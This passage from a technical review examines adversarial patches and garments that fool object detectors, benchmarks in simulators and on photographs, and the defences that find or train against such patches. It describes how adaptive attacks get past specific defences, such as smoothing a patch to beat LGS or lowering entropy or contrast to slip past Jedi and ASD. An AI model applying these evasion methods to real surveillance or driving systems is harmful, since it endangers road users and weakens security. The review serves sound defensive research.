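Attackers who build a pattern on substitute models can improve its chances of transfer by using several at once and minimising a weighted sum of their losses:

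$$\min_p \sum_{k=1}^{n} w_k\, \mathbb{E}_{x,t}\big[L_k(A(p, x, t))\big]$$

A(p, x, t) is the patched photograph, as before. L_k is low when model k makes the intended error, and w_k is that model's weight in the sum. The toaster sticker and AdvAD are both examples.

A simplified calculation shows what extra substitutes can and can't do. Suppose each model's score changes in proportion to small changes in the patch, all the models are equally sensitive, and the gradients of any two models have a cosine similarity of ρ. A patch computed on one model then has ρ times the effect on another that a patch computed for that other model would have. With n substitutes, the effect on an unseen model is

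$$\rho\,\sqrt{\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}}$$

The table uses an invented similarity of 0.2. Each percentage gives a patch's effect on a model as a share of the effect that a patch computed for that model alone would have.

| Substitutes | Effect on each substitute | Effect on an unseen model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 20% |
| 2 | 77% | 26% |
| 4 | 63% | 32% |
| 10 | 53% | 38% |

Adding substitute models strengthens the patch on the unseen model and weakens it on the substitutes. Both columns approach 45%, so even a huge number of substitutes wouldn't match a white-box attack. Real networks aren't linear, and these percentages don't predict results on them, but they help explain why AdvAD's gain was modest on a detector outside its training.

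Attackers can also aim at features that many models share. Detectors often begin as networks that have already learned to label photographs, and their inner layers may respond to similar edges and textures. Instead of lowering a final score, the program makes an inner layer's output for the patched object resemble its output for plain background:

$$\min_p \lVert F(x') - F(b) \rVert^2$$

F is the layer's output, x′ is the patched image and b is an image of the background. The program behind the switchable infrared panel works roughly like this. If the target model relies on the same features, it should miss the object too.

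Both methods often fail because the program changes the pattern in whatever way lowers the substitute models' loss fastest, and that change may exploit a quirk of those models. The target model may combine the same features differently, divide the image into blocks at different places, or use another kind of attention.

### Forty-eight detectors in a simulator

PADetBench, which Lian and colleagues published in a journal in November 2025, covers 23 attacks and 48 detectors in more than 8,000 evaluations. They loaded the patterns into CARLA, a driving simulator, and rendered 7,200 images of each for the main tests, combining three objects, ten kinds of weather, five distances, 16 camera directions and three locations. Every pattern appears in the same views, and the controls are the plain object and the object with random noise on it.

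On cars, the patterns lowered the detectors' average recall by up to 50%. ACTIVE exceeded a 70% success rate on some detectors, while other patterns stayed below 20%. On people, the average loss of recall was under 20%, and some success rates were negative, meaning the detector found more people with the pattern than without it. AdvTexture, the repeating clothing pattern, worked best. Lian and colleagues think the car patterns did better because their makers had optimised them on 3D models, whereas most of the patterns for people began as flat patches. Lian's team had already spread the flat patches over the whole body, because patches on the front alone did much worse.

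Lian and colleagues say most car patterns worked poorly against recent detectors, and they name the YOLO series and DDQ, a transformer-based detector, among the most robust. That conclusion depends heavily on the measure used. They prefer recall because they think it measures a hiding attack more directly. The table shows their recall figures for cars beside the AP figures from the same tests.

| Detector | Recall: plain car | Random noise | ACTIVE | AP: plain car | Random noise | ACTIVE |
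|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 0.846 | 0.479 | 0.268 | 0.772 | 0.375 | 0.141 |
| DETR | 0.746 | 0.328 | 0.232 | 0.636 | 0.114 | 0.048 |
| DDQ | 0.983 | 0.976 | 0.972 | 0.809 | 0.550 | 0.457 |
| YOLOv5 | 0.975 | 0.979 | 0.967 | 0.886 | 0.760 | 0.744 |
| YOLOv8 | 0.975 | 0.919 | 0.903 | 0.929 | 0.791 | 0.761 |

ACTIVE's success rate on DDQ is 1% measured by recall but 44% measured by AP. A likely reason is that standard COCO scoring counts an object as recalled even if its box has a very low confidence score. The paper describes the 0.5 in its measures as a confidence threshold, but in COCO scoring 0.5 is the minimum overlap between boxes. If Lian and colleagues used the standard scoring, DDQ still drew boxes around the cars, but many of those boxes may have had scores too low for a real system to use. YOLOv5 and YOLOv8 look fairly robust on both measures.

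On these five detectors, the random noise lowered AP by 63% to 89% as much as ACTIVE did. Much of ACTIVE's apparent success therefore comes from covering a car in something unfamiliar. The noise had a smaller effect relative to ACTIVE in the earlier tests on a simulated Audi.

About 30 of the 48 detectors use the same underlying network, ResNet-50, so they aren't 48 independent tests of transfer either. But detectors that share this network can still differ in how vulnerable they are. DETR and DDQ both use it, and ACTIVE cut DETR's AP by 92%, about twice the drop for DDQ.

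In a smaller test of stop-sign attacks, RP2, the method behind Eykholt's stickers, lowered recall by at most 0.074 on any of the 48 detectors. The ShapeShifter sign, which had fooled Faster R-CNN throughout the drives in a car park, lowered that detector's recall only from 0.891 to 0.861. This doesn't refute the original drives, because the version of Faster R-CNN was probably different and the recall figure may again include boxes with very low scores. But it suggests that their success depended on the exact model and on how the researchers counted detections.

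Lian and colleagues attribute the gap between their results and those in the original papers to newer detectors and harder conditions. To test the effect of conditions, they removed rain, snow, fog, night and long distances. Several attacks on YOLOv7 then became notably more effective, in line with results in the ACTIVE paper. The benchmark also includes patterns made to fool depth estimation or overhead cameras, and their poor results on it are weak evidence of how well they work for their intended use.

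### Digital patches on real signs

REAP replaces the simulated street with photographs. Hingun and colleagues took 14,651 road signs in 8,433 street photographs and worked out how a patch on each sign would look. From four points on the sign's outline, their program calculates how to tilt and stretch the patch. It then adjusts the light:

$$P' = \alpha P + \beta$$

P is a patch pixel's original value, and P′ is its value in the photograph. β is the sign's 20th-percentile pixel value, and α is the difference between its 80th and 20th percentiles. If a sign in shade has percentiles of 0.15 and 0.45, a black patch pixel becomes 0.15 and a white one becomes 0.45, so the patch keeps only 30% of its contrast. To check the method, the researchers photographed 11 signs in four settings, with and without a printed patch, and chose the adjustments that best reproduced the printed patches.

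They compared this with a common shortcut in which a program pastes a clean drawing of a sign, with the patch on it, onto a background. The attacker had full access to the detector in both tests. The table gives success rates for the version with 11 groups of signs, first for the shortcut and then for real signs.

| Patch | Faster R-CNN | YOLOF | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 inches | 73% / 39% | 89% / 39% | 57% / 28% |
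| 10 × 20 inches | 88% / 56% | 91% / 53% | 73% / 38% |
| Two of 10 × 20 inches | 99.6% / 82% | 100% / 86% | 96% / 84% |

The shortcut overestimated how well every attack worked and couldn't predict which kinds of sign were most vulnerable. When the researchers left out the light adjustment, the success rate rose by 23 points on YOLOF and 14 on Faster R-CNN. Simplifying the geometry had a smaller effect.

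Hingun and colleagues conclude that patches threaten road signs less than people had believed. Their conclusion is fair for small patches, but the two large patches still succeeded more than 80% of the time. These large patches cover about as much of the sign as the stickers in some earlier physical experiments, so REAP's results fit the high success rates in those experiments quite well. REAP provides little evidence about transfer between ordinary detectors, because the researchers measured transfer only on models they had trained to resist patches.

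### One patch, thousands of views

A REAP photograph shows each sign from one position. Yuan and Zhang wanted to move the camera around a patch in a real place, so they rebuilt scenes from photographs with 3D Gaussian splatting. This method represents a scene as many small, coloured, partly transparent blobs, which a program can render from new positions. Their program, AdvScene, adds blobs that reproduce the patch and keeps them close to the object's surface.

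A test of AdvScene compared its renderings with photographs of printed patches in seven scenes, with about 305 images per scene. Each patch was designed to make a vision transformer give a chosen wrong label. The test paired each photograph with an AdvScene rendering of the same view and a simpler version made by warping a flat patch onto the image.

| Distance and viewing angle | Printed patch | Flat overlay | AdvScene |
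|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m, under 15° | 62.6% | 50.0% | 58.6% |
| Under 1 m, over 45° | 0.2% | 59.9% | 0.0% |
| 1–3 m, over 45° | 66.9% | 55.6% | 61.6% |
| Over 3 m, under 15° | 24.7% | 13.9% | 42.2% |
| Over 3 m, 15–45° | 20.2% | 8.3% | 34.8% |
| All images | 45.3% | 51.7% | 46.0% |

Yuan and Zhang report 99.3% consistency with the physical tests, but this figure is 100% minus the gap between the two averages in the last row. If half of the real attacks succeeded, a simulation that got every image wrong would score 100%, because the averages would still match. Beyond 3 metres, AdvScene badly overestimated how often the patch worked, and the flat overlay was more accurate. AdvScene's clearest advantage is at close range and a steep angle, where the overlay predicted frequent success but the printed patch almost never worked.

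The researchers then rendered 2,457 views of each of 87 other scenes, 59 centred on everyday objects and 28 from driving. Most patches worked best near the view used to compute them, and weakened as the camera moved sideways, up or away. Rolling the camera mattered little, because the patch stayed the same size and kept its place on the object. Larger patches were stronger, but still failed at long distances and steep angles. In the driving scenes, the effect depended on which way the camera moved, because a car passes a roadside sign on one side and moving in one direction makes the view of the sign more oblique. YOLOv8 and RT-DETR, a transformer-based detector, were also vulnerable from different positions.

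Expectation over transformation made patches work from a considerably wider range of views. Without it, a patch had almost no effect away from its original view. Most of the benefit came from simulating changes in geometry, while simulating only blur, noise and image compression hardly helped. This doesn't contradict REAP's result on lighting, because Yuan and Zhang didn't vary the light in their scenes.

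They also moved patches between scenes, for example by putting a patch computed for a book in one scene onto books in others. The classifier then gave the chosen label only slightly more often than it did without a patch. However, the program had computed each patch from a single view of a single scene, and Brown and colleagues averaged over many photographs to avoid this problem. The result therefore shows that a patch made for one scene may fail in another, but not that every patch will.

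### What holds outside the simulator

Simulation makes fair comparisons possible because researchers can change one condition and keep everything else the same. Nobody can photograph 23 patterns from the same positions in the same sunlight, and testing them on a public road would be dangerous.

A texture loaded straight into a simulator is never printed. REAP adjusts a patch's lighting with two numbers, which can't reproduce a reflection or a shadow across half the patch. Yuan and Zhang say their renderings leave out print defects, surface reflections, motion blur, weather and camera processing, among other things. A sticker outdoors also fades, gets dirty and peels, so a test with a fresh pattern may overestimate how long it will work.

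Some of the findings, including PADetBench's gap between cars and people, come only from simulation. That gap may also partly reflect which patterns the researchers chose. In Yuan and Zhang's test, printed patches almost never worked at steep angles within 1 metre but did very well at steep angles between 1 and 3 metres, so the effect of viewing angle is less regular than the simulations suggest.

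The evidence that patterns weaken with distance is much stronger. Yuan and Zhang's printed patches worked about 60% of the time when viewed nearly head-on from within 3 metres, but only 25% of the time from farther away. Zheng and colleagues' printed patches also weakened as the camera moved back. There is also evidence that patterns transfer poorly. ACTIVE's effect varied enormously across simulated tests, and most of the sign attacks that Wang's group tried on production cars failed.

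## Can a patch be found and erased before it does harm?

A program can find and erase many adversarial patches before the image reaches the detector, but it usually does much worse when the attacker knows how it works. Most such programs mark the pixels that seem to belong to a patch, then blacken, blur or repaint them. The detector runs on the result without needing to be retrained. The program doesn't need to restore what was behind the patch, because a detector can often recognise a person with a black square on their chest.

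To find a patch, a program needs some feature that distinguishes the patch from the rest of the scene. An attacker who knows which feature the program uses can try to make a patch without it.

### Sharp changes between pixels

Naseer, Khan and Porikli (2018), in *Local Gradients Smoothing*, used contrast as the clue. Their method, LGS, assumes that a patch packs many abrupt changes of colour into a small area. It has three steps:

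1. Measure how sharply the pixel values change at each point, and rescale the results to run from 0 to 1.
2. Divide the image into overlapping blocks of 15 by 15 pixels, and ignore every block in which the average is 0.1 or less.
3. In the remaining blocks, replace each pixel value x with

$$\hat{x} = x\,(1 - \lambda g)$$

Here g is the rescaled change at that pixel and λ sets the strength, with λg capped at 1. In the strongest setting, λ was 2.3, so a pixel with a value of 0.80 and a g of 0.3 drops to 0.25, and any pixel with a g above 0.43 turns black.

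Inception-v3 labelled 75.6% of ordinary photographs correctly, but only 11.0% when a patch covered 2% of each image. Local gradients smoothing (LGS) raised accuracy on the patched photographs to 70.9%, but lowered it on the ordinary ones to about 71%. A smoother patch is the obvious way to beat LGS, and attackers often make their patches smooth anyway so that they survive printing.

### An attacker who knows the defence

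Naseer and colleagues computed the patches in that test against the unprotected classifier. In an adaptive attack, the attacker computes the patch against the classifier and the defence together. This is the proper test of a defence, because stopping older patches doesn't show that it can stop patches designed to get past it.

Naseer and colleagues tested LGS against an adaptive attack using BPDA, a shortcut that leaves the defence out of the gradient calculation, as if LGS returned the image unchanged. The attack succeeded on 18% of images, compared with 88% without a defence. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) still describes LGS as the defence most resistant to BPDA.

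But BPDA was the wrong attack to use. LGS darkens the pixels that the attacker is adjusting, so a gradient that ignores the darkening is a poor guide to how to adjust them. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, instead calculated the gradient through the smoothing formula. The table shows the accuracy of a classifier protected by LGS.

| Patch size in pixels | Attack that ignores LGS | Attack that includes LGS |
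|---|---|---|
| 42 × 42 | 78% | 14% |
| 52 × 52 | 75% | 5% |
| 60 × 60 | 71% | 3% |

The defence failed even though these attackers could put the patch only in the corners of the image. Chiang and colleagues also broke digital watermarking, a defence that masks areas with an unusually strong influence on the classifier. Accuracy with the smallest patch fell from 56% to 13%.

LGS withstood the first adaptive attack it was tested against but failed against the second, although the defence hadn't changed. A failed adaptive attack is therefore weak evidence for a defence unless the attack was strong.

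### Learning what patches look like

In *Segment and Complete* (SAC), Liu, Levine and colleagues (2021) trained a network to find patches instead of choosing by hand which clue to look for. The method assumes that new patches will resemble the ones in its training images and that the defender roughly knows their shape.

The researchers first attacked Faster R-CNN to make 55,000 patched images and trained a second network to mark every pixel as patch or background. They then computed patches that this second network missed and trained it on those too.

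The network's mask often has holes, so SAC fills them in by assuming a square patch. It considers every possible square of a few set sizes. For a square s pixels wide, it counts the pixels d at which the square and the network's mask disagree, and covers the whole square if

$$\frac{d}{s^2} \le \gamma$$

Suppose γ is 0.3 and the real patch is 100 pixels square, or 10,000 pixels in all. If the network finds 7,500 of them and wrongly marks 400 others, its mask differs from the real patch at 2,900 pixels, or 29%, and SAC covers the entire patch. If it finds only 6,500 and wrongly marks the same 400, the difference is 39% and part of the patch may remain. Full coverage is guaranteed only when the network's mask is close enough to the real patch, and the network may not produce such a mask.

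Liu and colleagues tested SAC with an adaptive attack on Faster R-CNN, using patches 100 pixels wide. Mean average precision was 0.49 without a patch and 0.14 with one. The first version of the network raised the score only to 0.19. Extra training on patches that the network had missed raised it to about 0.41, and filling in the square raised it to 0.44. SAC also did well in their tests against circular, triangular and other patches.

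There is less evidence from real photographs. In the reported test, SAC cut the success rate of printed patches from 7.97% to 2.17%, but the test set had 138 photographs, so this is a drop from 11 successes to 3.

A patch unlike the training images can defeat SAC even if its designer knew nothing about the defence. When Zheng and colleagues tested SAC on the pattern from the "invisibility cloak" pullover, AP was 0.04. After they retrained SAC on a more varied training set that did not include this pattern, AP rose to 0.71.

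### Disorder and unfamiliar pictures

Tarchoun, Ben Khalifa and colleagues (2023), in *Jedi*, assume that a patch contains more disorder than the scene around it. They measure disorder by entropy, which for a small window of the image is

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log_2 p_v$$

where p_v is the share of the window's pixels with value v. A window of 64 pixels has an entropy of 0 if they are all the same shade, 1 if they are half black and half white, and 6 if every pixel is a different shade. Entropy ignores how the pixels are arranged. A fine black and white chequerboard has a very low entropy but would strongly trigger LGS.

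*SpaNN* (2025) sets out the steps of a version of Jedi that also reports attacks:

1. Compute a map of the entropy around each pixel.
2. Set a threshold using typical values from clean images, and discard everything below it.
3. Pass the remaining fragments through an autoencoder, a network that here completes them into whole patch regions.
4. Fill those regions in from the surrounding pixels.
5. Run the classifier on the original and the repaired image, and report an attack if the labels differ.

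According to Tarchoun and colleagues, Jedi finds 90% of patches on average and undoes up to 94% of successful attacks. An attacker can try to evade it by using a few flat colours, which lowers the patch's entropy. Zheng and colleagues argue that this also weakens the patch, and for small patches they seem to be partly right. When Zhang and colleagues designed square patches to evade Jedi, Faster R-CNN still had an AP of 0.64 with Jedi, compared with 0.37 without a defence. But the AdvCaT pattern, which covers a whole garment and has only four colours, reduced AP to under 0.01 with or without Jedi.

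DIFFender repaints the patch with a text-guided diffusion model. According to Zheng and colleagues, one prompt helps the model locate the patch and another helps it restore the area. The defense relies on the patch looking different from the ordinary pictures the model was trained on, so it can fail when the patch looks like an ordinary picture. DIFFender hardly helped against a picture of a Pomeranian that attackers had made with Stable Diffusion, the same family of models DIFFender uses for repainting.

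### Wavelets and whole garments

These methods mostly look for a patch with a clear edge, which a patterned jacket doesn't have. Zhang and colleagues designed their adversarial spectrum defence (ASD) for patches and whole garments. It looks for unusually strong contrast at several scales. The program converts the image to grey and splits it into blocks of two by two pixels. For a block with a and b in the top row and c and d below, it computes

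$$h = \tfrac{1}{2}(b+d-a-c) \qquad v = \tfrac{1}{2}(c+d-a-b) \qquad q = \tfrac{1}{2}(a+d-b-c)$$

and then the strength √(h² + v² + q²). These are the details of a wavelet transform, which separates fine patterns from coarse ones while keeping track of where they are. If the left pixels are 0.9 and the right ones 0.1, the strength is 0.8. If they are 0.52 and 0.48, it is 0.04.

The program averages the strengths over neighbouring blocks and marks any area where the average exceeds a threshold of 0.17. It repeats this on smaller versions of the image to find coarser patterns, doubling the threshold each time because the strengths double too. It then blurs all the marked areas. An object's own outline can look like a coarse pattern, so the program runs the detector on four versions of the image, from unblurred to fully processed, and combines the boxes.

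A low-contrast patch gets past this check. If every pixel is between 0.415 and 0.585, no block can exceed the threshold, yet such a patch cut Faster R-CNN's AP to 0.59. Zhang and colleagues therefore combine ASD with a detector trained on attacked images with correct labels, a method called adversarial training. The table gives Faster R-CNN's AP under adaptive attacks.

| Pattern | No defence | ASD alone | Adversarial training alone | Both |
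|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square patch | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| Patch on a T-shirt | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.62 |
| AdvTexture, whole garment | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.70 |
| AdvCaT, whole garment | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

The combination is clearly better than either part alone, especially on AdvTexture. Camouflage in a few muted colours remains the hardest case. With YOLOv8, LGS plus adversarial training scored 0.60 on AdvCaT, compared with 0.53 for ASD plus adversarial training.

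The paper's theoretical argument for the combination has a gap. Zhang and colleagues prove that a faint change to an image produces only weak wavelet details. From this they conclude that a pattern with weak details must be a faint change, which adversarial training can handle. That doesn't follow, because a flat grey square on a black shirt has no detail except at its edges but greatly changes every pixel it covers. The experiments are better evidence for the combination than the proof is.

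They also tested 192 video frames of people in each of the two printed garments. ASD with adversarial training reached an AP of 1.00 on both, but adversarial training alone reached 0.99 and 1.00. This was an easier test because the makers had designed the garments to fool an undefended detector.

### Ninety-four thousand images

The best comparison of these defences is the benchmark Zheng and colleagues presented at ICCV 2025. They used 13 attacks on 11 detectors to make 94 patches, and put each patch into 1,000 images. They tested 11 defences, of which nine find and remove patches and two offer a proof. In the main test, the attacker knew the detector but not the defence. The table shows AP for "person" with the nine defences that find and remove patches.

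| Defence | Clue | No patch | Hiding patches, mean | Hiding patches, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.93 | 0.31 | – |
| NutNet | areas that a network trained on clean images can't rebuild | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| PAD | areas that don't fit their surroundings | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.41 |
| NAPGuard | resemblance to known patches | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.47 |
| LGS | sharp pixel changes | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.30 |
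| Ad-YOLO | resemblance to known patches | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.27 |
| SAC | resemblance to known patches | 0.93 | 0.61 | 0.21 |
| Jedi | entropy | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.19 |
| Zmask | unusually large values inside the detector | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.06 |
| DIFFender | areas that look wrong to a diffusion model | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.12 |

All nine methods help a good deal on average, but their worst-case results are much less reassuring. Two of the rows need to be read with care. Zheng and colleagues changed LGS to black out the areas it finds, because smoothing has little effect on patches that are already smooth. They also had to rebuild part of DIFFender because its published code was incomplete, so its low score may not be entirely due to the method itself.

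PAD takes about 30 seconds per image, which is too slow for live video. It also did worse than many of the other defenses on printed patches, because it tended to mistake people for patches and erase them.

Most of the patch finders did poorly on patches that resemble ordinary pictures. The next table gives AP after each defence for Thys's patch and for two patches that look like dogs, one made with a GAN and the other with a diffusion model.

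| Defence | Thys's patch | Dog from a GAN | Dog from a diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.34 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| SAC | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Ad-YOLO | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| NAPGuard | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| DIFFender | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| NutNet | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| PAD | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

SAC did not help against either dog patch, and DIFFender made the first one more effective. But the dog patches were weak attacks even without a defence, so there was less loss to recover. If AP without a patch was about 0.93, as in the main table, PAD recovered around 60% of the loss from Thys's patch and 50% to 60% of the loss from the dogs, so natural patches were hardly a special problem for it.

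Zheng and colleagues argue that natural patches escape detection because they differ from the patches used to train the finders. Researchers had previously thought the cause was a lack of fine detail, but Zheng and colleagues found little difference in fine detail between natural patches and others. When they retrained SAC, Ad-YOLO and NAPGuard on their own collection, AP rose by 0.15 on average. The average gain was 0.10 on five patterns in the training collection and 0.29 on two that were not, though those two had started much lower. This supports their explanation for finders that learn from examples, but it is little evidence about LGS or Jedi, which look for a fixed property.

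The benchmark shows that how accurately a defence outlines a patch is a poor predictor of how well it protects against attacks, though some papers judge defences by this measure. NAPGuard drew by far the most accurate outlines, but attackers had the lowest success rate against NutNet, whose outlines were only average.

For example, suppose a patch has 1,600 pixels. One mask covers 1,200 of them and nothing else, so its IoU with the patch is 0.75. Another covers the whole patch and 4,800 pixels of wall, so its IoU is only 0.25, even though it leaves none of the patch behind. Zheng and colleagues recommend measuring the AP of the attacked object instead of IoU. They say it agrees well with defence performance, which is almost true by definition, but it is still the right thing to measure.

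How a defence fills the area left by an erased patch matters less. Black worked slightly better than grey, and repainting the area gave mixed results, so a slow diffusion model may not be worth the extra time for this step.

Zheng and colleagues found that adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence, could get past many of the defences. SAC was easy to bypass, and adding a smoothness term to the patch's loss weakened LGS. PAD held up well, DIFFender did better than NutNet, and Jedi and Zmask were fairly robust. They conclude that the defences that best resist such attacks use complex or random models, or target a property most patches need.

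SAC kept most of its accuracy in Liu's own adaptive test, a very different result from the benchmark's. This may be because Liu's patches were squares much like the training examples, while the benchmark used patches made by many methods.

PAD's good result is less secure than it looks. Zheng and colleagues could not calculate a gradient through PAD's large segmentation model, so they only made their patches blend in with the surroundings. An attacker could estimate that gradient through repeated queries, as black-box attackers do, or, for DIFFender, average over the diffusion model's randomness, as in expectation over transformation. Until someone tries these attacks properly, PAD and DIFFender might still prove weak, as LGS did after looking strong against a poor attack.

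### Ten thousand false alarms

Even a good finder can be impractical if patches are rare. Suppose a camera network records 10 million frames, 100 of which contain a patch. A finder that catches 95% of the patches and wrongly flags 0.1% of the clean frames would flag 95 frames correctly and about 10,000 wrongly.

| Illustrative example | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frames with a patch | 95 | 5 | 100 |
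| Frames without a patch | about 10,000 | about 9,989,900 | 9,999,900 |

Fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. Catching every patch would add only five true alarms, so the operator would gain much more from reducing false alarms. For half of the alarms to be real, the finder would have to flag no more than about one clean frame in 105,000.

Requiring several flagged frames in a row would remove random errors, but a striped jumper may look like a patch in every frame. Comparing the model's output before and after erasing, as in Jedi's last step, should help more. Erasing part of a hedge by mistake rarely changes the output, so the program would raise no alarm.

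If the program erases the area without raising an alert, nobody has to check 10,000 frames, but mistaken erasures still reduce accuracy. In the benchmark, NutNet raised AP by 0.46 on images with a patch and lowered it by 0.03 on images without one. If these figures could be averaged over frames, NutNet would improve overall accuracy only when more than about 7% of frames contained a patch. Below that share, an operator might still accept the loss, because missing a deliberate attacker could be much worse than missing an ordinary passer-by.

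## Can a model be trained to withstand patches?

Training a model on patched images can make it much harder to fool. In one test, a patterned garment reduced an ordinary detector's average precision for "person" to almost zero, while a detector trained to resist attacks scored 0.60. But this training can take many times more computation than usual, and a model that resists every patch in the tests may still fail on a new one.

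### Two loops

Researchers call the method adversarial training. Its objective, in the form used by Mądry and colleagues, is

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)\Big]$$

The part in square brackets is the attacker's task described earlier, finding the change δ that makes the loss L largest. The defender wants weights θ that keep this worst-case loss low, on average, over the training images x and their labels y. A program approximates this with two loops:

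1. In the inner loop, it keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the patch on each training image over several steps to raise the loss.
2. In the outer loop, it keeps the patch fixed and updates the weights so that the model is more likely to give the correct answer despite it. It then returns to the inner loop with new images.

The program has to compute new patches after each update because the old ones may no longer fool the model. Each step in computing the patches takes a forward and backward pass through the network, as does the weight update. With ten such steps, each update takes about eleven passes instead of one, so two days of training become about three weeks.

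### Why resisting faint changes isn't enough

Much of the research on adversarial training uses faint changes to the whole image, and a model that withstands those can still fail on a patch. Suppose training raised the toy classifier's score for the sign from 0.15 to 0.22. The faint change lowers the score by 0.2, so it would no longer flip the answer, but the five-pixel patch would still flip it because it lowers the score by 0.25.

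In *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019) tested networks on digital versions of Sharif's eyeglass frames and Eykholt's stop-sign stickers. Face recognition models trained against faint changes got fewer than 40% of faces right under strong attacks with the glasses. The most robust of them also recognised fewer than 70% of unaltered faces, compared with 98.9% for the ordinary model. On the stop signs, most versions of this training did little or no better than ordinary training.

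The training did work against faint changes. When the attacker could change every pixel by up to 3% of its range, one trained version still recognised 74% of the faces, while the ordinary model recognised none. The networks could therefore learn to resist an attack, but this training had prepared them for faint changes rather than patches.

### Patch training for classifiers

Wu's group then trained classifiers on images containing a rectangle with a computed pattern. Searching for the worst position and pattern together would be very slow, so their program first moves a plain grey rectangle around the image to find where it raises the loss most, then computes a pattern for that position. A 7-by-7 rectangle has 676 possible positions on a 32-by-32 image of a road sign, so a faster version uses the gradient to pick ten promising positions and tests only those.

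The resulting classifier correctly identified over 90% of the stickered stop signs, or about 85% with the faster version, even though the only patches in its training images were rectangles. Its accuracy on ordinary road signs of all kinds was about 95%, compared with 98.7% for the original model. This is a good result, but the sticker test used only 40 stop signs.

*Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches* (Rao, Stutz and Schiele, 2020) trained classifiers on patches that could move while they were being computed. After each step, the program tried shifting the patch two pixels in each of four directions and kept the shift that raised the loss most. The patches covered 6% of the image and stayed off its centre. Half the images in each batch had no patch, to preserve accuracy on unpatched images. The table shows the share of images that the classifiers got wrong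 without a patch and with a moving patch.

| Patches in training | Small photographs: no patch | Attacked | Road signs: no patch | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.7% | 100% | 2.7% | 98.8% |
| Random noise | 9.1% | 99.9% | 2.0% | 79.9% |
| Computed, always in one place | 10.1% | 85.1% | 2.1% | 93.9% |
| Computed, in random places | 9.1% | 63.3% | 2.1% | 16.4% |
| Computed, moving | 8.8% | 45.1% | 2.7% | 10.6% |

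Training on patches of random noise helped little, so the model has to train on patterns that fool it. It also has to train on patches in many parts of the image. Accuracy on unpatched images hardly changed. Rao and colleagues suspect that patched images are so unlike ordinary ones that learning to handle them doesn't interfere with recognizing ordinary ones.

Moving the patch isn't always the best use of computing, though. On the photographs, the model trained with moving patches needed 125 forward passes per patch. Another model used only 50, all to optimize the pattern rather than the position, and had a lower error under attack, 35.7%. On the road signs, moving the patch was worth the extra computation.

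These error rates also overstate the danger from a printed sticker, because the attacker computed a separate patch for each image. When Rao's group computed one patch for many photographs, the ordinary model got 74.8% of them wrong, while the model trained with moving patches got 9.1% wrong, about the same as without a patch.

### PBCAT

Detectors make this training harder because one photograph may show ten people, each of whom could carry a patch. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PBCAT*, a paper for the ICCV 2025 conference, estimate what the earlier methods would cost if they handled each object separately. With ten objects, ten inner steps and four positions to try at each step, Rao's approach would take 500 passes per update. PBCAT takes one. It prepares each training image as follows:

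1. Choose a random place for a square patch inside an object's box, usually near the centre. The patch's width is 0.28 times the box's diagonal, so in a box of 100 by 200 pixels it is 63 pixels wide and covers a fifth of the box.
2. Divide the patch into 64 small squares and keep the 32 where the loss is most sensitive to changes in the pixels, as measured by the average size of the gradient.
3. Change the pixels in those 32 squares by up to a quarter of the brightness range, in the direction that raises the loss.
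4. Add a faint change to the whole image, up to 1.6% of the range per pixel.

The total change is

$$\delta = \text{Apply}(\delta_p \odot M,\, x) + \delta_g$$

where δ_p is the change within the patch, M is the mask that keeps the chosen squares, Apply puts them in place on image x, and δ_g is the faint change everywhere. The patch's position varies because a detector could otherwise learn to work out where the box is from the patch. Each object has only a 50% chance of getting a patch, so the detector also learns from plain ones.

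The saving comes from a technique called free adversarial training. The backward pass that computes the gradient for the weights can also provide the gradient for the pixels, so the program updates both at once. It uses each batch of images eight times in a row, which lets the patches develop over several steps, and makes an eighth as many passes through the whole collection. However, the patch is always one update behind the weights, so it is probably weaker than a patch from a full inner loop.

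Training Faster R-CNN took 44 hours on eight graphics cards, compared with 34 hours for similar training with faint changes only. For two other detectors, the increase was about 50%. These times exclude the training of the starting network, which other researchers had already trained against faint changes. Li and colleagues say such a starting network is necessary, and they tested no YOLO models because no suitable one was available.

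### Results on patches and clothes

In the main tests, the attacker had full access to the detector. Adversarial training adds no separate filter to get past, so computing a pattern directly on the trained detector is already an adaptive attack. The table shows Faster R-CNN's AP for the "person" class after different kinds of training.

| Changes in training images | Thys's patch | AdvTexture garment | AdvCaT garment |
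|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Faint changes | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| Whole square patches | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Whole square patches and faint changes | 0.73 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Random half of each patch and faint changes | 0.59 | 0.14 | 0.47 |
| PBCAT | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.56 |

(Two of the paper's other tables give 0.63 for PBCAT on AdvTexture.)

PBCAT did best on all three attacks, and its lead on the garments is impressive because it never trained on a whole garment. In the same comparison, none of the ten defences without adversarial training scored above 0.06 on either garment. Patch training by itself didn't help here, even against a patch. Adding whole patches to the faint changes helped against Thys's patch but made the detector worse on both garments, so choosing the squares by gradient seems essential. Larger training patches didn't help with the garments either.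 In a version with 16 squares, doubling the patch's width halved AP on AdvTexture, perhaps because the larger patch hides too much of the person.

PBCAT slightly reduced accuracy on unpatched photographs of people, with an AP of 0.954 compared with 0.962 for ordinary training. Li and colleagues acknowledge a slight loss, but they give no score on unpatched images for the 80 kinds of object in COCO, the collection they used for training.

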